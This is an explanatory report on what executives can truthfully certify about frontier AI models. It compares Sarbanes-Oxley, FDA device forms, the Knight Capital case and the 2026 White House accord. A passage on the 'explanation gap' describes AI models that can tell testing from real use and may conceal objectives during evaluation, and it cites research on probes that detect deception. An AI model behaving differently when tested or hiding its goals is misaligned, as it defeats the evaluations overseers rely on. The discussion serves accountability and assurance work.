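# What corporate executives can truthfully attest about AI models they do not understand

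## What an executive attests, and what not understanding a model means

An attestation is a formal signed statement that something is true, which other people are entitled to rely on. Company leaders have long signed them, for example about their accounts or the data behind a new medical device. Governments now want signatures from the leaders of artificial intelligence companies too. On September 29, 2026, six of them joined President Trump in signing a two-page White House accord on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to run internal controls on those models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House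 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

An accord of this kind is a set of promises about future conduct. An attestation goes further because the signer states that something is already true, and can be wrong on the day of signing. With AI models, this risk is of an unusual kind because the executives who would sign did not build the models, and the people who did cannot fully explain how they behave.

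### A form on the day before release

Suppose that a company plans to release a new model on a Wednesday. On Tuesday afternoon the general counsel hands the chief executive one page:

> I am the chief executive of the company. I certify that the model will not give meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. I make this statement to the best of my knowledge, having read the safety team's summary of its tests. I understand that the company and I may face penalties if the statement is false.

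The form is invented, but similar documents have been proposed or are already in use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan says the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities and risk assessments before or when they deploy it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses an equally short form for many medical devices. In its *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, a company officer certifies "to the best of my knowledge" that all the data in the filing are "truthful and accurate" and that the company has omitted no material fact.

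Any such form has five elements: who signs, what the signer claims, how confidently, on what basis, and what happens if the claim is false.

It matters who signs because outsiders usually cannot check the claim themselves. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish the certifier, who vouches for the claim, from the assessor, who checks it. On Tuesday's form the chief executive is the certifier and the safety team is the assessor, and both work for the company that wants to sell the model. Cihon and colleagues call this self-certification and note that it creates a conflict of interest, which audits and liability rules can sometimes offset. They also point out that customers cannot learn some facts about a product no matter how long they use it, such as how extensively its maker tested it. The public has to rely on insiders for those facts.

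Such forms have similar wording, but their signers can be claiming quite different things. The device officer vouches for the data in a filing, while the chief executive on Tuesday is vouching for how a model will behave in future conversations with people the company has never met.

"To the best of my knowledge" is a knowledge qualifier, which limits a statement to what the signer knows or believes, so the signer can be telling the truth even if the statement turns out to be wrong. Goulston & Storrs' *2023 Trends in Private Target M&A* (2024) describes two points that lawyers negotiate when they use such qualifiers in company sales. The first is whether "knowledge" means only what a person actually has in mind or also constructive knowledge, which is what that person would have learned by making proper inquiries or doing the job properly. The second is whose knowledge counts. In the American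 Bar Association's studies of such deals, the share of agreements that counted constructive knowledge rose from 52% in 2005 to 92% in 2023, and by then nearly all of them named the people or group whose knowledge counted. Tuesday's form settles neither point, so it is unclear whether an executive who never asked the lead evaluator a question has signed truthfully, or whether the evaluator's doubts count as the executive's own.

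Auditors express confidence differently, through reasonable assurance. *AS 1000*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines it as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". This means the auditor has checked carefully enough that an important error would probably have been found. An auditor must do this work before giving reasonable assurance, whereas a knowledge qualifier narrows the promise and requires no checking unless the drafter adds a duty to inquire.

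Nobody has settled how much work is enough for frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. The paper places the best current practice at level one and describes levels three and four as not yet feasible.

Tuesday's statement rests on a summary that the executive has read. Another FDA form, the *Premarket Notification Class III Certification and Summary*, requires more. Its signer certifies having made a "reasonable search" of what is known or available about a device's reported safety and effectiveness problems, and attaches the results. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe two ways for an auditor to gather evidence: test the system directly, or examine the tests, policies and records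 that the company has already produced. A chief executive nearly always has less direct evidence than either method provides, at best someone else's account of the records. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. Tuesday's form gives no test date or model version.

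The penalties for a false statement vary widely. Mascellino reported that Trump called the White House accord morally binding, but it imposes no fines. The FRONTIER Act's transparency and reporting rules would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Many false-statement laws impose liability only if the person also had scienter, a guilty state of mind that usually means knowledge or recklessness. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for securities cases, *18.5 Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*, the defendant must have known the statement was false or shown reckless disregard for whether it was true. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, one the defendant knew about or could not have missed. An executive who signs Tuesday's form after an honest but hurried reading may therefore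 be wrong, and even negligent, without having the state of mind that such a law requires.

### Outcome, process and evidence claims

The claim can be redrafted more freely than the other four elements. The general counsel could have put any of these three sentences about the same model and the same danger before the chief executive. The figures are made up.

| Kind of claim | Sentence on the form | What would make it false |
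|---|---|---|
| Outcome claim: how the model behaves or will behave | "The model will not give meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon." | One person, at any time after release, getting such help |
| Process claim: what the company did or has in place | "Before release, our safety team ran every biological-weapon test listed in our published framework." | Records showing that the team skipped a test |
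| Evidence claim: what the tests showed, with their limits | "In those tests the release version refused 970 of 1,000 requests; we did not test requests spread over several days." | A misreported number, or a known limit left out |

The last column shows why the choice matters so much to a signer. Company records can settle the process claim on the day of signing, and the evidence claim too, if the staff kept their data. Company records can't settle the outcome claim, because it is a prediction about every future user.

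The claims rank in a different order by their relevance to public safety. A company can run every test on its list and still release a dangerous model if the list was poor. Its evidence claim can be accurate even if the tests missed what mattered. Only the outcome claim is about what people outside the company care about, so readers tend to interpret any claim an executive signs as an outcome claim.

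Drafters can also blur the kinds of claim. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims, that a model scored some figure on a benchmark, from normative ones, that it is safe enough or adequately mitigated. One of their examples is "External red team found no CBRN uplift above threshold". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults, and CBRN uplift means added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sentence is worded as an evidence claim, but Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that companies almost never publish the test protocol or their reasons for the threshold, so a reader cannot judge how thoroughly the red team tested or whether the threshold is sensible. They would scale the claim to the evidence, so that a developer that cannot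 let even confidential reviewers see its material may still report what it found, but may not base a conclusion such as "below threshold" on it.

Claims about process can likewise become claims about the model. An executive who says the company has safeguards is stating a fact about the company, but calling them adequate also requires a judgment about what the model will do with them in place. The White House accord leans toward the stronger claim, since it calls for internal teams to check that controls operate as intended and for outside auditors to assess whether they work. An executive who signed such a finding would be attesting to more than the existence of a procedure.

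### Three ways of not understanding a model

People often say that an executive "does not understand" the company's model, and the phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies.

In the most common case, the staff know something the executive does not, such as that the model did worse in one language or that a test ended early. Large companies have ordinary ways to close this briefing gap. Under Amazon's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the evaluation team reports any model that crosses a critical capability threshold to senior leadership, through the senior vice president for the development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for reducing the risk and read the safeguards evaluation before a go/no-go decision. They don't need to be able to build a model to do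 this, as long as they get a candid report and enough time to question the people who wrote it.

Scattered knowledge is a harder problem, because the relevant facts exist inside the company but no single person knows them all. Suppose that evaluators tested the model on Thursday with a filter in place, and that on Monday a product engineer relaxed the filter because it was blocking chemistry students. The evaluators can truthfully report that the model passed, and the engineer that the change was a routine fix. A chief executive who relies on both reports signs something false, even though nobody has lied. Brundage and colleagues urge auditors to examine whole organizations for a related reason, which is that a sound finding about one component can mislead people who treat it as a finding about the system. Naming a group whose knowledge counts, as the deal lawyers do, helps somewhat by bringing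 the people together, but somebody must still compare what they know and notice the conflict.

Even the company's best researchers, with full access to the model and unlimited time, may be unable to explain why it answers as it does. If so, there is an explanation gap, and they cannot predict with confidence what the model will do in a situation no one has tried.

People who keep a ledger or run a pump are seldom in that position. Each entry in a ledger stands for a transaction, so an accountant who doubts a total can trace it back to an invoice. Engineers chose each part of a pump for a purpose, and the physics of pressure and flow lets them infer from a few test runs how it will perform under conditions between those they tested. With a neural network, engineers choose a design, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network's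 outputs improve. The staff can print out every number and repeat every multiplication, but they lack a reliable account of which numbers do what, so they can't work out from the numbers how the network will behave on a new request. The contrast has limits, since ledgers contain estimates and pumps sometimes fail for reasons that take years to find. But researchers have found that some AI models can tell a test from real use, so a model could behave differently when tested, whereas a pump runs the same whether or not an inspector is in the room.

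Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build their argument on that last difference. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had the objective, so the company cannot tell from the record which one it has. They add that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is not yet mature enough to close this gap. They do cite work in which simple classifiers reading a network's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers, with a 1% false alarm rate. These classifiers detect deception more than they explain it, and outside verifiers seldom get the access needed to use them, but the results suggest that the gap can narrow. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that ordinary behavioral testing is often adequate for narrower matters, such as measuring demographic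 bias or showing that a model has a given ability.

Delegation helps with some of these conditions much more than others. A chief executive can close a briefing gap by asking the head of safety, who can get the answer from the lead evaluator. Sub-certifications, the signed statements of subordinates on which a senior signer relies, make that chain formal. They work for scattered knowledge only if one of the signers has the job of reconciling the others' statements. They do nothing about an explanation gap, because the researcher at the bottom of the chain cannot explain the model either. Everyone can answer honestly "to the best of my knowledge", and the chief executive will still not have the explanation. Hiring a better-informed outsider does not supply it. At the highest of the levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company,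 and would then know what the company knows, including that it cannot explain the model.

People who accept all this still disagree about what Tuesday's form should contain. Some think the executive should certify the company's controls, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of US executives for financial reporting. Others think the executive should vouch for the product itself, as with medical devices and automated vehicles. A third group wants the company to publish its evidence, including its limits, and the executive to attest only that what it published is accurate. A fourth wants independent outsiders to sign instead of the executive.

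## The case for certifying controls, as Sarbanes-Oxley does

A large company records millions of transactions a year, and no chief executive can check them all. People who want executives to certify controls argue that a leader can still answer for the system that does the checking: who may approve a payment, which staff reconcile the accounts, and how the company finds out when a procedure has failed. These procedures are the company's internal controls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to sign statements about them. Congress passed the act after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, whose former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later told a jury that he did not understand accounting.

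The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A chief executive can't know every answer a model will give, but does decide how many evaluators the company employs, how long they have before a launch, and whether the head of safety can stop it. Nobody has to explain a neural network to check whether the listed tests ran or who approved a change to a filter. The chief executive has more power over these facts about the company than anyone else. Certifying controls also lets a regulator act early. If a developer has no procedure for shutting off a model that misbehaves, its certificate is false the day it is signed, even if the model never does any harm.

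### What sections 302, 404 and 906 require

Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), has six numbered paragraphs, which both officers certify in every annual and quarterly report. They state in the first that they have reviewed the report, and in the second and third that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results. The second and third paragraphs come closest to an outcome claim, because they concern whether the accounts are right. The knowledge qualifier protects an officer whose subordinates have hidden the truth.

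Congress let the officers limit what they say about the numbers to what they know, but the fourth paragraph has no such qualifier. In it, the officers state that they are responsible for the controls, designed them so that important information reaches them from others in the company, evaluated them as of a date within the 90 days before the report, and have presented their conclusions in the report. Officers can hardly plead ignorance here, since they know whether they carried out an evaluation.

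In the fifth paragraph, the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. They must also identify for the auditors any material weakness, a flaw serious enough to let an important error through.

Under the sixth paragraph, the signing officers report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation. A similar rule would be especially useful for AI. In the earlier example of the engineer who relaxed a filter after the tests, a chief executive signing under such a rule would have to ask what had changed, and the answer would reveal the conflict.

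Section 404 also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion on the controls too. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, management may not call the controls effective if it has found even one material weakness. The company must report the weakness even if its accounts are correct. An AI developer under an equivalent rule would have to disclose that it had skipped a required review, even if the model it released turned out to be harmless.

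Section 906, the criminal provision, requires a separate written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. In it, the two officers certify that the report complies fully with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies this knowing it is untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the officer acted willfully. The statement has no knowledge qualifier, but the crime requires knowledge, and The Federal Criminal Attorneys, a defense firm, lists good-faith reliance on information from others as a possible defense. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under the section.

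### How sub-certifications carry statements upward

The act does not mention sub-certifications, but companies adopted them because the fourth paragraph of section 302 requires controls that bring information up to the officers, and a chain of signed statements is a convenient way to show that such controls exist. A typical chain starts with the finance manager of each business unit, who signs that the unit followed company policy and lists any exceptions. Division heads then sign for the units under them. A committee of lawyers and finance staff decides which exceptions belong in the public report, and the finance chief and chief executive sign last.

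Most of a certification's value is in its list of exceptions. A manager who would not raise a problem in a meeting must either write it down or sign a statement that there is none, and the company keeps the document. At an AI developer, the lead evaluator could sign for the version tested and name the tests that ended early, and the product lead could list every change made since the testing.

A mistake can also pass all the way up the chain, as it did at Knight Capital, a securities firm whose chief executive had to certify the controls over an automated system.

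### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, applies to brokers that can send orders straight to a stock exchange. They must keep controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

On August 1, 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sent its customers' orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that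 stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

Most of the missing controls that the SEC identified were ordinary. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, or automatically linked the firm's financial limits to its trading. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Before the market opened, Knight employees received 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they did not generally read such messages. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there as well.

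The SEC also faulted the certificate that Knight's chief executive had signed in March 2012. The rule requires the chief executive to certify that the firm's controls comply with it, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. Nobody had intended the error, and the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed sub-certifications in a report with a similar error, and all eight believed that Knight was in compliance. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (*Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013).

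Better wording on the form would not have prevented the loss. Nine people would have signed a false statement in good faith. The bigger problem was the review behind the signatures. According to the SEC, Knight's staff had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. After a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market in October 2011, losing nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that weakness without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

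The Knight case suggests that a signature alone is not enough to make a company look hard at its systems. But it also supports certifying controls, because Knight could have prevented the Power Peg failure without foreseeing it. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. An AI company can likewise require a second person to confirm which version of a model, with which filters, is about to go live, and its chief executive can find out whether that happens.

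The rule expects signers to inform themselves before certifying, as a later case shows. The chief executive of a Utah broker settled SEC charges of signing a certificate without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, or reasonably inquiring into the annual review. Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* quotes the SEC as saying that it had never before charged a broker's chief executive with violating this certification requirement. Knight's chief executive had at least read a report and believed it, and the SEC charged only the firm.

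### Facebook, New York and California

The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook extended certification to a system that changes constantly. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged privacy violations and to run a detailed privacy program, which includes a documented review of every new or modified product before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. The order also requires an outside assessor to gather facts and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions. Zuckerberg does not have to certify that user data will never leak. Certifying this program is closer to certifying AI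 than certifying a ledger is, because engineers keep changing the product and one person cannot follow every change.

New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies gives executives something truthful to sign when their company has not complied. The original 2017 rule allowed only an annual certificate of compliance. Since the state amended it in 2023, a company must file one of two documents by April 15 each year. It can certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year, if it has records sufficient to demonstrate this. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it did not materially comply, identify the provisions it missed, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer sign either version. An acknowledgment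 does not excuse the violation, but without that option a careful executive would have to choose between missing the filing and stretching the word "materially".

California requires an executive to personally sign privacy risk assessments, including those for some automated systems that make important decisions about people. *Executives to Face Perjury Charges for Company Data Practices*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Kronenberg, gives April 1, 2028 as the date for the first filings. The signer must belong to the executive management team, be directly responsible for compliance with the assessment rules, and know enough to provide accurate information. Compliance staff and outside lawyers cannot sign instead. The firm argues that this puts executives in an impossible position, because even the engineers who build the automated systems often cannot fully explain them.

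The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require a narrower attestation than that warning suggests. The executive attests that the business conducted the required risk assessments during the period, and declares under penalty of perjury that the information submitted is true and correct. Much of that information is about the assessments, such as how many the business conducted and which kinds of processing they covered. An executive can verify those facts without being able to explain a hiring model, and does not have to swear that the model is fair. One part of a separate certificate, for cybersecurity audits, may be harder to sign. Kelley Kronenberg notes that the signer must state that the business has not tried to influence the auditor, and that statement may cover the conduct of thousands of colleagues.

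### The White House accord beside Sarbanes-Oxley

The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers that an accountant would recognize: the company's controls, the internal team that checks them, the outside auditor and the board committee. According to Mascellino, the controls are to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and after release. They are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems. The board committee is to make sure that the problems the others report get fixed.

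The accord originally set no dates, but the companies have since accepted five commitments, which Stan lists. The December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor also applies to forming the internal team and announcing a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

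| Element | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls protect | The accuracy of published accounts | Safety during training and deployment |
| Internal check | Officers evaluate the controls and publish their conclusion | A company team checks that the controls operate as intended |
| Outside check | At larger companies, a registered auditor gives a yearly opinion | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, with no deadline for finishing |
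| Board | An independent audit committee | An independent committee |
| Standard for judging the controls | A recognized control framework | Minimum internal standards, due in January 2027 |
| Recurring executive signature | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | None |
| Penalty for a false statement | Fines and up to twenty years in prison | None in the accord |

Executives signed the accord, among them Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg for Meta. But none of its five dated commitments calls for an executive to attest that the company has kept its promises or that any of its controls work. So Zuckerberg has to sign regular certificates about Meta's privacy program but doesn't have to sign any about the safety of its AI models.

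The sequence of dates is also odd for an auditor. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. The auditors could spend the early weeks planning, or they could help a company see what its standards lack. That help can compromise an audit, because the auditor may later have to judge its own advice. For this reason, Sarbanes-Oxley bars an auditor from designing a client's financial information systems.

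The accord's second layer, confirming that controls operate as intended, could overlook missing controls. Knight's compliance staff did a similar review in 2011 and did not examine the router. The outside assessment could make up for this, but only if the assessor is allowed to look for missing controls as well as check that existing ones operate.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the accord is only two months old and that Congress has passed nothing comparable. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start". Mascellino reports that the accord leaves open turning its measures into law. Adding a signature would be a fairly small change. Without a new statute, a company's board committee could ask the chief executive for an annual certificate on the first three layers, with the internal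 team's and auditor's findings attached. An executive who signed a false certificate might lose the job, but would not face the penalties of section 906 without legislation.

### Proposals to extend the act to AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, compares today's AI industry with corporate accounting before 2002. In both, companies know far more than the public, profit from favorable reports, and report on themselves without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. The paper proposes legislation that would adapt four parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. The legislation would also add two rules that have no counterpart in financial regulation. Companies would have to disclose the humanlike features they design into their products, which the paper blames for users'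 misplaced confidence, and nobody could escape responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person.

The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley is persuasive about incentives. It also explains why the proposal comes as a package, since a certificate from an executive whom nobody audits gives little more assurance than a press release. The comparison is less persuasive about what executives would certify. The preprint would have companies verify capabilities and judge whether a system is appropriate to deploy, and those judgments are much closer to claims about outcomes than a statement that a control exists is. A legislature could copy the signature requirement from section 302 and still not know what executives should certify.

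AI is also complicating the original Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Finance departments now use language models to propose accounting entries and draft explanations of why results changed. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, argues that this weakens the basis on which officers sign. When people prepared a figure, the officer relied on a chain of employees who could each explain their judgment. A model leaves a gap in that chain because it cannot testify or take an auditor through its reasoning as a financial controller can.

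Sampath, a manager at a Big Four consulting firm, describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold in its rules. The payment data was wrong, so the company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. The control had worked as designed, but it only tested whether each payment obeyed the rules, not whether the data was correct. An officer asked to justify signing the resulting accounts could have pointed only to that control.

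Sampath recommends a remedy that stays within the Sarbanes-Oxley method. A person keeps the final say over anything that enters the published accounts, the company tests the model as part of the control, and the finance department sets the thresholds rather than the IT department or the vendor. This is practical because the officer doesn't have to certify the model. Someone can check an entry the model proposes against an invoice or a contract and reject it if it is wrong. But a company that sells the model itself has no such document to check most of the model's answers against.

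### Controls without an accepted standard

The main objection to certifying AI controls is that AI safety has no settled definition of the errors those controls should prevent. Auditors can call financial controls effective because accounting standards define a correct set of accounts, in enough detail that a second team can often recompute a disputed figure. A material weakness is a flaw that could let a material error into those accounts. An AI developer can certify that its controls against biological misuse are effective, but people who disagree about how much help from a model is too much will disagree about whether the certification is true.

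Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor, and a customer might mistake a favorable report on a narrow set of controls for approval of the whole model. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

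Part of the reply is that the duty to report on controls came before the standard for auditing them, and gave people a reason to write it. Congress passed section 404 in 2002, and the PCAOB, which the same act created, adopted its first standard for auditing internal controls in 2004. Something similar may be starting with AI. Desai points to a new joint offering from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. It combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But the comparison is limited, because accountants had decades of standards for the accounts themselves before anyone asked them to report on controls in this way.

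Cybersecurity is a better precedent. There is no accepted standard for when a bank's network is secure, and criminals break into even well-run banks. New York's rule avoids this problem by specifying controls, including yearly penetration tests by hired experts who try to break in, and extra proof of identity at login. An executive can check whether the bank has these controls and certify the answer. The market access rule requires more judgment, since its controls must be "reasonably designed", but the SEC could still list what Knight lacked without a theory of how every trading program might fail. Regulators could do the same for frontier models by requiring a named person with authority to halt a release, a record of every change after testing, and a tested procedure for withdrawing a model.

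This reply works for the process claim, though a certificate, as usual, is only as good as the standards it covers. Who sets them therefore matters a great deal, and under the accord each company will set its own minimum standards in January.

New York's second document would make the transition more honest. A developer that had hired its auditor by December 31 but had not finished its standards could file an acknowledgment stating which controls were missing and when it expected to have them.

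## The case for vouching for the product, as with medical devices and automated vehicles

People who want executives to vouch for the product itself point out that a company can follow all its procedures and still release one that injures people. A certificate about procedures does little for a patient or pedestrian if the device or car is dangerous. Because the company chose to release the product and earns money from it, its leaders should answer for what it does, even if they can't explain how it works.

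Makers are also in the best position to find faults. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care providers' groups are lobbying the FDA on this ground to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The providers have an interest in the outcome, since doctors may escape a duty that falls on the maker. But a hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't inspect its training data or repeat its maker's tests, and it makes little sense to hold people fully responsible for a mistake they could not have prevented.

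On this view, a company should wait if its executives do not know enough to vouch for the model. If the chief executive in the earlier example cannot honestly sign that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, the company should keep testing, sell the model for fewer purposes, or hold it back. With a process claim, the company never has to make that choice, because an executive can truthfully sign that the tests took place whatever the results were.

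Medical devices and automated vehicles are the usual precedents for vouching for a product. In both fields, the law holds companies, and sometimes their executives, responsible for dangerous products, but hardly anyone signs a plain statement that the product is safe.

### What the FDA's forms cover

Many medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, also called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The filing includes the truthful-and-accurate statement quoted earlier. By writing "I believe to the best of my knowledge" on the FDA's form, the signer certifies only a belief, limited to what he or she knows. The signer must be a responsible person at the company, not a consultant who prepared the filing.

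The second form, which requires a reasonable search for reported problems, is for companies claiming equivalence to a device in class III, the highest-risk class. The regulation, eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission*, limits it to types of device that were on sale before December 1, 1990, and for which the FDA has not yet required full premarket approval. The signer of the FDA's form certifies the search, claims to be "aware of the types of problems" the device is prone to, and vouches for the attached summary, again qualified by what the signer knows. The search must include similar devices on the market, so a maker cannot look only through its own complaints.

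The first certificate is an evidence claim about the contents of a file, and the second adds a process claim about a search. Neither signer states that the device is safe or that it works. Both certificates would still be true if a company tested a heart monitor on 400 patients, reported every result correctly and won clearance, and the monitor later failed in people with a rare heart rhythm that nobody had tested.

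The second form would be worth copying for AI. A developer's chief executive could certify that the company has made a reasonable search of everything known about dangerous failures of its own model and of similar models from other companies, and attach a summary. An executive can sign that without understanding a neural network, and someone at the company would have to do the search.

The FDA reviews a company's submission and decides whether the company may sell the device for the stated use. The submission must include proposed labels that describe the intended use and the directions, and a comparison with similar products, supported by data. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what else to include for AI-enabled devices. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists a description of the device, validation of its performance, a plan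 for managing risks, and labeling that explains its limitations to users. The executive in the earlier example would be making a much broader judgment about a model, with no agency's decision to rely on.

### How an AI device can change after clearance

A clearance covers the device the company submitted. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to file again, which is slow for software that its maker improves by retraining it on new data. In 2022 Congress gave companies an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA explains how to write one in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a nonbinding document whose current version it issued in August 2025.

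A plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the company lists the specific changes it intends to make and the performance it expects afterward. In the modification protocol, it commits to the data it will use, the way it will retrain the model, the tests the new version must pass and the way it will tell users. In the impact assessment, it describes the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it authorizes both, the company can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan can also cover changes that software makes automatically.

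Developers must keep the test data separate from their development work. The FDA recommends that the test data come from patients like those who will use the device, and generally from different sites than the training data. Otherwise a model might do well by recognizing something peculiar to one hospital's scanner, and the test would not reveal it.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has a plan to reduce false alarms by retraining, provided that the share of real emergencies the software catches does not fall below a set margin. If the new version passes, the company updates the label and releases the software. In another version of the example, staff notice that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method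 for testing predictions, so the company needs a new submission. Developers of general-purpose models are regularly in this position because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales. This is stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley duty to report changes in controls, because the company must set the tests before making the change. An executive could truthfully vouch for limits of this kind, even for a model that changes every month.

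### Dotterweich, Park and the powerless officer

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also makes it a misdemeanor to ship an "adulterated" or "misbranded" product across state lines, even for someone who did not know that anything was wrong with it. The Supreme Court has applied this to executives in two cases that together established the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which an executive can be guilty without having signed anything.

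Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of its shipments were misbranded or adulterated. The jury convicted Dotterweich but failed to reach a verdict against the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority accepted that the law could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong, but reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who at least had a chance to inform themselves rather than on a "wholly helpless" public.

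*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned a much larger company, Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Its chief executive, John Park, worked in Philadelphia. FDA inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park about it. When the inspectors returned some months later, conditions were better but there were still signs of rodents. Park testified that he had asked the vice president for legal affairs about the letter, had learned that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it, and could not have done anything more constructive. Prosecutors pointed out that the FDA had already written to him about similar conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt the system he was relying on. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

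The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and said the government must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Executives have a duty to look for violations and fix them, and to put measures in place to prevent them. An executive who claims to have been "powerless" to prevent the violation must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the executive did have the power. The Court added that the law does not require what is objectively impossible.

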